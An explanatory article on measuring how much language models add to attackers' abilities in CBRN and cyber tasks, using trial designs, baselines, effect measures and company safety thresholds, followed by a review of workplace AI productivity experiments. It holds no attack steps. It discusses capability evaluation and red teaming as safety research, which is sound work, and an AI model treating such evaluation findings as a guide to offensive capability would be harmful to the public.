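# Measuring how much language models add to attackers' abilities, using the methods of productivity research

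## What marginal uplift is and what it is measured against

Marginal offensive uplift is what access to an AI model adds to a person's ability to carry out an attack, beyond what that person could already do with search engines, documentation and existing tools. The attack may be breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Researchers apply the idea mainly to large language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, write code and operate software. A company about to release such a model, or a government deciding whether to restrict one, has to work out what people could do with the model that they could not do without it.

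Most safety testing looks at the model alone. Testers give it fixed sets of questions, ask specialists to grade its answers, or try to get it to produce harmful text (red teaming). Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search.

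A model can give expert answers without making its users much more dangerous. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with a model that Amazon had not yet released and others with only a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which were model-assisted. The share of model-assisted plans they rated at expert level ranged from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. But the model-assisted plans were better than the search-engine plans by enough to pass the team's threshold for material uplift only in the radiological field.

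### Two outcomes for one person

Statisticians define an effect of this kind through potential outcomes. Each person has one result they would get with the model, Y(1), and one they would get without it, Y(0). That person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), on whatever scale the researcher has chosen, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the model misleads someone into a worse result. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. The paper calls the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of the trials find no gain in performance.

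Nobody can observe how one person performs both with and without the model at the same time. Testing the same person first without the model and then with it does not isolate the model's effect, because the person has already worked on the problem by the second attempt. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, one group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The team calls the improvement "revisionist uplift". The group that never received the model did not return for a second day, so the trial cannot show how much the revised plans would have improved from another four hours of work without the model. The team's comparison between groups on the first day, which they call "generative uplift", does not have this problem.

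Comparing people who already use AI with people who do not fails for another reason. Suppose that 40% of the people who use a model complete some hacking task, against 20% of those who do not. The gap of 20 points is a sum:

(average uplift among the users) + (what the users would have achieved without the model − what the non-users achieved)

If keen and capable people take up new tools early, the users might have reached 35% without the model. In that case, the model added 5 points, and the other 15 points come from differences between the people who use it and those who don't.

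Random assignment removes that second term. When chance decides who gets the model, the two groups would on average have done equally well without it, so the results of the group without access can stand in for the other group's missing outcome. Randomised controlled trials (RCTs), long used in medicine, rely on this reasoning.

This logic holds only if access means the same thing for every participant and one participant's access does not change another's result. Both conditions can easily fail in these studies. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. Participants also talk to each other, and it is hard to keep a comparison group from using AI.

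A trial also measures only an average effect. If the success rate rises from 20% to 30%, the model may have helped one person in ten succeed who would otherwise have failed. It could instead have helped two in ten succeed and caused one in ten to fail, which would produce the same success rates. The difference matters for security because a few determined people can do more harm than many who would have given up anyway. Those determined people do not volunteer for experiments, so researchers recruit students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real attackers.

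### Four ways to state an effect

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 100 participants to use a search engine alone and another 100 to use a search engine and a model. Twenty people complete the task without the model, and 30 complete it with the model. The median time to completion is ten hours without the model and six hours with it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
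| Percentage-point difference | 30% − 20% | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | 30% ÷ 20% | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (20 ÷ 80) | 1.71 |
| Time ratio | 6 hours ÷ 10 hours | 0.6 |

The percentage-point difference is the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, which a government needs to estimate how many more attacks to expect. The risk ratio is the proportional change in the success rate. The odds ratio compares successes per failure in the two groups, and many papers report it because logistic regression, a standard statistical method, produces it. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare and further from it when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 75% is a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 3. A reader who mistakes an odds ratio for a risk ratio will therefore overstate the effect, sometimes badly.

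Time ratios can also mislead, because people who fail have no completion time. If a model helps slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, the average time among finishers can rise even though the model has made everyone faster.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio as the standard measure for harmful tasks:

U = (performance of humans with AI) ÷ (performance of humans alone)

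A U of 1 means no uplift, and a U of 5 means that people perform five times as well with the model. When the outcome is success or failure, U is the risk ratio. Its proponents value it because it has no unit, so researchers can compare tasks scored on accuracy, speed or quality. This advantage is limited because U depends on where the scale starts. If a panel rates plans from 0 to 10 and the average rises from 1 to 2, U is 2. On a scale from 1 to 11, the same improvement would raise the average from 2 to 3, and U would be 1.5.

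The choice of measure can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. Gupta and colleagues instead require a rise of at least 10% of the scale's range, which is ten percentage points when specialists estimate a probability of success between 0 and 100%. A model that lifts success from 2% to 10% reaches a U of 5, but the rise is only eight points. If a model lifts success from 40% to 60%, the rise is twenty points, but U is only 1.5. Once unaided success exceeds 20%, no model can reach a U of 5, because that would require a success rate above 100%.

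If nobody in the comparison group succeeds but someone in the other group does, the ratio's denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do without it, and they want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. The definition is sensible, but applying it to a small trial is risky because a comparison group can score zero by chance. If each of 20 people has a one-in-ten chance of success, all 20 will fail about one time in eight, and a single success in the other group then produces an infinite U. The flag is also the same for a rise from zero to 1% as for a rise from zero to 90%, so the percentage-point difference needs to be reported beside it. If nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio is undefined and the trial has a floor effect, meaning that the task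 was too hard to show whether the model helped.

### What the comparison group may use

Each of these figures depends on how well people do without the model, which in turn depends on the baseline, the resources researchers let them use. Paskov and colleagues heard that baselines vary widely, from basic internet search alone to human experts or alternative software. One interviewee gave the example of studies of GitHub's AI programming assistant Copilot, which compare it with the tools programmers already had, including autocomplete.

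In the table below, novices using a hypothetical model succeed at an attack task 45% of the time. Only the comparison group's resources change.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 3% | 42 | 15 |
| Search engine only | 10% | 35 | 4.5 |
| Search engine with AI summaries | 15% | 30 | 3 |
| Search engine and existing attack tools | 25% | 20 | 1.8 |
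| An older model | 30% | 15 | 1.5 |
| The best downloadable model | 40% | 5 | 1.1 |

The same model multiplies success by fifteen or raises it by an eighth, and both statements are correct.

A comparison group with no internet access shows how much usable knowledge the model has, but it has little bearing on real attackers, nearly all of whom are online. In 2022, search alone was a fair stand-in for what attackers would use without the model. Since then, the large search engines have started putting AI-written summaries above their links. A trial that allows ordinary search now gives the comparison group a language model's help, while removing the summaries leaves a kind of search that the public no longer gets by default.

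In computer security, an attacker without a language model can often buy tools or services instead, and some tools are free. Free programs scan networks for known flaws, and criminals rent out malware and phishing kits to customers with little skill. A novice who can buy a working kit needs less from a model than one who has to build it, so a trial that leaves out such services will overstate marginal uplift for the attacks they cover. An ethics board is very unlikely to let participants hire criminals, so researchers would have to estimate this part of the baseline indirectly, for instance from what the services cost and how often they work. Biology has no market of that size, so a search engine and textbooks are closer to what a novice could actually use.

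Comparison with an older model suits a company that wants to know what an upgrade adds. Downloadable (open-weight) models are a harder case. Their developers publish the numerical parameters, so anyone can run or modify the model on their own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, explains why this matters. A developer who serves a model from its own computers can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model, but an open release permanently removes those options. Attackers will therefore continue to have access to the released model, and the baseline can't fall below what it offers. It may also be cheap to use. One long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5, and an estimated $46 with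 the open-weight GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

In practice, people who have the model would also use the other resources and may gain from them, although the table is based on the assumption that they gain nothing. Suppose both groups receive existing attack tools, and the model is good at explaining them. Success might then rise from 25% with the tools alone to 75% with the tools and the model. The percentage-point difference would be 50, up from 35 in the table's search-only case, while the risk ratio would be 3, down from 4.5. Adding tools to the baseline shrinks uplift if the model replaces those tools, but can increase uplift in percentage points if the model makes them easier to use.

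### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The dispute over downloadable models made the choice of baseline a policy question. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that a case for restricting such models has to rest on marginal risk, meaning the harm that an open release makes possible beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing technology already permit. Their six-step assessment identifies the threat, establishes the risk that exists without open models, lists the defences already in place, presents evidence of additional risk, considers how hard that risk is to defend against, and states its assumptions. They applied these steps to published research on misuse, including work on cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found the research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk.

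The argument is strong. If a library book holds the same instructions, withholding the model prevents nothing and gives up its benefits. AISI counts private hosting, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. Whether the burden of proof is met can also be tested, since a trial with a suitable comparison group can estimate the excess.

The objection concerns repeating the comparison year after year. Suppose that novices succeed at some attack task 10% of the time and that each year's best new downloadable model adds 8 points. A regulator who opposes only releases that add at least 10 points over the models already available will oppose none of them, yet after five years novices will succeed 50% of the time. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which small changes in the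 reference point hide a large change in absolute capability. Paskov and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, which is to keep a baseline for so long that it represents conditions that no longer exist.

How fast the reference point moves depends on how far downloadable models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days, using an index that puts general ability on one scale over time. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better downloadable model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

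General ability is an uncertain guide to skill at attacks, and open-weight models appear to trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model on the group's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. AISI's July estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI based its estimate on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks without active defenders, and it considers the network evidence weaker because there were fewer networks than tasks.

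In AISI's December 2026 follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap had broadly held, but openly available models had become more capable at cyber tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match a closed model from June on three new, better-protected simulated networks. The baseline has therefore shifted, because anyone with the necessary hardware can now run a considerably stronger model, but someone who watches only the gap sees little change since July.

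These scores come from models working alone, so they are only a rough guide to human uplift. Judging by them, a closed model's lead over the best downloadable one lasts around half a year in cybersecurity. After that, its marginal uplift falls towards zero, even though attackers are no less capable than before. A large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, so the downloadable model in its comparison group may be out of date by the time the study is published.

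The two sides of this dispute are largely answering different questions. The current baseline is the right one for deciding whether withholding a particular model would prevent any attacks, because that depends on what attackers can already get. Decisions about how much to spend on defence, or whether a whole series of releases has gone too far, depend on the total change in attackers' abilities, which has to be measured against a fixed baseline. A trial can support both kinds of decision if one comparison group uses the best current alternative and another uses the same tools from year to year.

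Using the current baseline creates another problem when every developer does it. One company can justify a release by pointing to a rival's model, and the rival can do the same. Each release then appears to add almost nothing, although together they have added a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could collectively weaken standards over time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 contains an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

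### The wording of company safety frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The frameworks describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and several use uplift as the test. Vaccaro and colleagues collected examples of the wording. OpenAI commits to tracking whether its models "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create biological threats. Anthropic considers whether a model can "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Google refers to assistance with "high impact cyber attacks".

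None of these phrases contains a number. "Meaningful" and "significantly" could refer to a percentage-point difference, a ratio or a saving in time, and the choice can reverse the conclusion, as in the example of a rise from 2% to 10%. The phrases also don't specify how sure a company must be before it acts. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and the thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

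The baselines that companies state also differ. OpenAI's April 2025 framework used a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Meta's baseline, as Gupta and colleagues summarise it, is "textbooks, internet, existing AI", which becomes stronger with every new model on the market. In their own framework, Gupta and colleagues count what a model adds "over what is achievable using other publicly available research or tools". Their trial used a traditional search engine as the baseline, although by 2026 the public tools included capable downloadable models. In the invented table above, the difference is either 35 points or 5, depending on the baseline.

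The intended user also varies. Most of the wording concerns novices, but in March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". A state programme already has laboratories and trained staff, so a trial comparing students with and without a chatbot cannot show whether a model has crossed that threshold.

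Gupta and colleagues come closest to a complete rule. They count uplift as material if at least one measure of plan quality rises by 10% of its range and the rise is statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Both conditions must hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. This rule is much better than "meaningful" because other researchers can apply it and dispute it. The thresholds are still a matter of judgement. A tenth of a rating scale has no fixed relation to expected harm, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections in this field because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

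Some thresholds involve no comparison. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. This description includes neither a human user nor a baseline. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework behind the threshold. An absolute threshold doesn't rise as competitors improve, but it also doesn't show how much a release adds for an attacker who could obtain similar abilities elsewhere.

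## Experiments on AI and productivity at work

Researchers have run randomised trials of AI models on ordinary work since at least 2022. Office and programming tasks are legal and fairly easy to score, and thousands of people have taken part, so these trials show how well each way of measuring uplift works in practice. Some trials randomise which people get the model, while others randomise which tasks each person may use it for. Economists have also studied firms that gave a model to a few of their staff at a time.

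### Randomising people

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, on office writing in early 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, consultants and grant writers, and paid each to write two short pieces typical of their jobs, for example a press release or a delicate email. After the first piece, they randomly chose who would sign up for ChatGPT. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so both groups spent about the same time on registration. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the writing without knowing which group it came from.

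On the second piece, the comparison group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of 40%, and their grades were 18% higher. Noy and Zhang used the first piece to allow for how well each person already wrote, which made these estimates more precise, and to help deal with dropouts. In the ChatGPT group, 11% of people left the study, against 6% in the comparison group. If the weakest writers left, the rest of the ChatGPT group would have looked better for that reason alone. Noy and Zhang calculated how far dropouts could have changed the results and found that the results held.

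Access to ChatGPT was assigned at random, but participants chose whether to use it. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used the chatbot on the second piece, and so did 10% to 20% of the comparison group. The 11-minute saving is therefore the effect of being offered the chatbot. Dividing it by the gap in use, 60 to 70 percentage points, gives a saving of 16 to 18 minutes for people who used the chatbot only because it was offered, assuming the offer affected their time in no other way. Trials of attack tasks need the same correction when people in the comparison group use AI against the rules.

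Most participants left the writing to ChatGPT. A third submitted its first answer unedited, and most of those who did edit spent no more than two minutes on it. Their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT answers, which Noy and Zhang had also sent to the graders. So quality rose largely because ChatGPT wrote better than an average professional, and people needed almost no skill to get that gain.

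In an earlier trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly programmers could write a simple web server. They hired 95 freelancers in 2022 and gave 45 of them GitHub's Copilot. The comparison group could search the web and consult the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which made the baseline realistic for the time. Programmers who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a time ratio of 0.44. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

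The average completion times cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. The success rate was seven percentage points higher with Copilot (confidence interval −11 to +25 points). The trial therefore gives good evidence that Copilot sped up people who could do the task anyway, but almost no evidence about whether it helped people who would otherwise have failed. For attacks by novices, the success rate is usually more important than speed.

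Access to a model can also make people worse at a task. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group either no AI, the model GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. Their 2023 working paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the published figures. On a product-development exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The right answer to a second case depended on clues in interview notes that GPT-4 missed. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% solved it, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting.

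These are negative uplifts of 14 and 24.5 percentage points, among well-paid professionals doing work close to their daily jobs. The consultants tended to trust the model's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion. The researchers call this uneven pattern a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks can look equally hard to a person while the model does one well and fails at the other. A trial that includes only one kind of task will therefore get the wrong sign for the model's effect on the other kind.

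Assigning each person to a single condition keeps the two groups separate but makes the estimate less precise. Some people are several times faster than others, and in a small trial those differences can hide the effect of the model. In the Copilot trial, the confidence interval for the time saving ran from 21% to 89%. The tasks also have to be short and self-contained so that outsiders can do them, and participants have little time to learn how to use the tool.

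### Staggered roll-out in a firm

Companies that buy an AI tool rarely let researchers assign it to workers at random. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, instead used the order in which a large American software company gave an assistant to its customer-support agents, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Only two people were available to train staff on it, so agents in the same team received it in different months. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 eventually received the assistant.

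The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose that agents who receive the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.6 resolved chats an hour, while agents still waiting for it go from 1.8 to 2.0 over the same months. The first group gained 0.6, but 0.2 of that would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 0.4. With thousands of agents and many starting dates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same comparison with a regression:

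y(i,t) = α(i) + δ(t) + β × AI(i,t) + γ × X(i,t) + error

Here y is the number of chats that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term α accounts for each agent's fixed level of ability, δ accounts for events that affect everyone in a given month, such as tax season, and X is the agent's experience. AI equals 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the effect of having it.

The assistant appeared to add 0.47 resolved chats an hour, or 24%, when the estimate left out the terms for individual ability and experience. Including them lowered the estimate to 0.30, or 15%, so about a third of the first estimate came from differences in the agents' ability and experience. Agents who received the assistant had been resolving 2.0 chats an hour before they got it, against 1.7 for agents who never received it.

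The regression assumes that, without the assistant, both groups would have improved at the same pace. Managers chose who went to the training sessions, and if they picked agents who were already about to improve, the estimated effect of the assistant would include that improvement. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each agent's starting date from the date when the first member of the agent's team received the assistant, which the agent's own prospects should not affect. The estimate rose to 0.55 chats an hour, so managers' choices are unlikely to explain the gain. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no record of which workers were in the control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all other agents and found similar effects.

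A roll-out covers months of real work with real customers, so it can show learning that a half-hour test would miss. When technical failures cut off the assistant, agents who had worked with it still resolved more chats than they had before receiving it. However, the result comes from a single firm, and the assistant's supplier had trained it to favour the habits of top-performing agents. People without the tool may also pick up tips from colleagues who have it, which would improve the comparison group and make the effect look smaller than it is.

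A firm-wide average can hide the fact that an AI tool slows some staff down. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, with separate results for five groups of agents. Using the AI assistant cut response times by about 12% in one group and lengthened them by about 9% in another. Customers of the group that slowed down were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to get in touch again within ten minutes.

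### Randomising tasks: METR's two developer experiments

When researchers randomly assign tasks, instead of people, to be done with or without AI, each person works under both conditions, so differences in ability largely cancel out. A small group can then give a usable estimate if each member does many tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, used this design to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers working on their own projects.

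For the first experiment, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had each worked for years on a large open-source project, meaning software whose code anyone can read and contribute to. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines, some of which use AI themselves. After other project members had reviewed the code, the developer reported the total time the job took. Screen recordings let the researchers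 check whether developers had followed the rules.

The developers finished 246 jobs and took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The gap in the raw averages was 34%, but the jobs on which AI was allowed happened to have slightly longer forecasts, so the researchers used the forecasts to correct for this. Because the developers defined and forecast each job before the coin flip, AI could not change what counted as a job. Studies that count lines of code or separate contributions lack this protection, since a programmer with AI may write longer code or split the same work into more pieces.

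Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they already knew their projects very well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The tools were unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of their suggestions, and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. The researchers warn that AI might well have saved time on a small new project or on unfamiliar code. An attacker who has just broken into someone else's system usually faces unfamiliar code, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how AI would affect the attacker's speed.

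METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which carry out a series of programming steps with little human input. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. Ten developers from the first experiment took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI saved time. Nor does it show that any savings were small, and METR considers the results unreliable.

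Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which caused problems for the experiment. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their jobs, chosen by coin flip, without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

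AI looks less useful than it is when developers leave the jobs it helps with most out of the experiment. Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Six take two hours with or without AI, and the other four take five hours without AI and one hour with it. The total is 32 hours without AI and 16 hours with it, a saving of 50%. If the developer leaves out two of the four jobs where AI helps, the totals are 22 and 14 hours, and the saving appears to be 36%. If the developer leaves out all four, the saving disappears. The remaining jobs are still assigned at random, so the estimate is correct for those jobs but too low for the developer's work as a whole.

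Refusals to take part have the same effect on the sample of people, because the developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. In the example, suppose the developer submits all ten jobs but abandons the long ones assigned to be done without AI. The finished jobs then average 2 hours without AI and 1.6 hours with it, so a true saving of 50% looks like 20%.

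All of these effects lower the estimated time savings, so METR considers its figures a likely lower bound. Nobody knows how much too low they are, because no times were recorded for the missing jobs and people. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers often did something else while an agent worked, which made their time hard to record, and some did a job more thoroughly under one condition than the other. METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the experiment is very weak evidence of how much.

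The same bias can arise in any uplift trial whose participants are used to AI, and it would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks prevents participants from holding tasks back, but it is less realistic than having them do their own work. Assigning each developer to one condition throughout also helps with that problem. However, it requires half of the participants to give up AI completely, which would increase refusals, and it lowers statistical power, the probability that the trial detects a real effect.

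### What people believe about their own speed

In METR's first experiment, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Specialists were also wrong, with 34 economists predicting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts a saving of 38%. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

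People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. Peng and colleagues asked their freelancers how much Copilot raised productivity, and the average answer was 35%. But the measured time fell from 161 to 71 minutes, which means a programmer could do more than twice as much in an hour. These freelancers were doing a short exercise, whereas METR's developers, working on long, familiar projects, thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Because the error can go in either direction, researchers cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a standard amount.

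METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave lower figures, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in one hour a data display that would have taken ten hours by hand. This is a tenfold gain in speed, but the researcher would not have built the display without AI, and it may hardly improve the project.

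METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. But surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they can reach people who would refuse to work without AI, the group that METR's second experiment lost.

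### Pooled results and broader tasks

Individual studies have found that AI does anything from cutting programmers' time by more than half to slowing them down. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 effect sizes from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The studies measured different things, including time and the number of contributions, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. The pooled effect was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, a typical programmer with AI does better than about 63% of programmers without it.

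That average describes few actual workplaces. Sampling error accounts for only 1% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a variance of 0.22, or a standard deviation of 0.47. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.33, most lie between −0.6 and 1.25, and roughly one setting in four has a negative effect. The confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.58 covers only the uncertainty about the average, so it is far too narrow to forecast the effect at the next company or project.

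Much of the variation in effects is between settings. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two could be zero. Maier and colleagues suggest that simplified tasks inflate the gains seen in laboratories. This is plausible, but their list of studies allows other explanations. All seven laboratory studies measured time, whereas most of the effects from companies and open-source projects were on counts of contributions or lines of code. All seven were also rated at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their design or conduct could have distorted the results. Across all settings, the average effect was 0.50 in studies with a higher risk of bias and 0.08 in those with a lower risk, a difference that could be due to chance.

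The pooled effect changed little as newer studies were added, and Maier and colleagues infer that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. The evidence for this is weak. At least nine of the 16 effects come from tools built on GPT-3.5 or older OpenAI models, and the search for studies ended in December 2025, so the analysis provides little evidence about the agents that programmers now use.

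Other occupations show a similar contrast between controlled and real settings. In *AI and jobs*, a research review, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. They classed a task as complex if it scored high on at least three of four features: required knowledge, unclear goals, dependence on other tasks, and need for context. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks.

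The pilot study in AISI's *AI and the future of work* covers a wider range of work. Researchers recruited 500 people online, chose four activities common in many jobs, and randomly assigned some participants to have access to a leading language model from early 2025. AI graders scored the answers, and human graders checked some of them. With AI, scores were 25% higher on average and people earned 61% more points per minute, but the time they took did not change significantly.

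These three results look inconsistent, because points per minute should rise by only 25% if the time is the same. "Not significant" does not mean zero, however. If the three estimates come from the same people and the same calculation, they imply that participants with AI took about 22% less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 = 0.78). The sample was too small to distinguish that saving from chance. The results for each task differ more than the averages suggest:

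| Task | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Drafting and specifying technical equipment | +23% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Planning and prioritising work | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Interpreting information for others | No significant change | −42% | +102% |

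AISI notes that the planning task required open-ended proposals, while the other three had definite answers. Measuring points per minute also implies that 10 points in five minutes are worth as much as 20 points in ten. This may be reasonable for routine office work, but it is a poor measure when a half-finished product is worth nothing, as is often the case in an attack.

### Whether AI helps weaker workers more

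Many economists think that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers, an idea known as skill-levelling. Whether it does the same for attackers is a central question for security. The number of people capable of an attack may grow quickly if AI mainly helps the least skilled, but if it mainly helps the skilled, existing attackers become more dangerous and few new ones appear.

Most of the early trials support the idea that AI narrows the gap between less and more skilled workers. In Noy and Zhang's comparison group, people who wrote a good first piece tended to write a good second one, with a correlation of 0.41. With ChatGPT, the correlation fell to 0.14. The comparison group is needed because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time even without help. Among customer-support agents, the less skilled resolved about 30% more chats per hour with the assistant, while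 the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Consultants in the lower half of an initial test improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. The same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score, but this would explain the whole difference only if the lower half had started at about a third of the upper half's score.

Studies within one occupation compare people whom an employer has already selected, so they leave out most of the variation in ability. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina with very different amounts of schooling. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss, worked through several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group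 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

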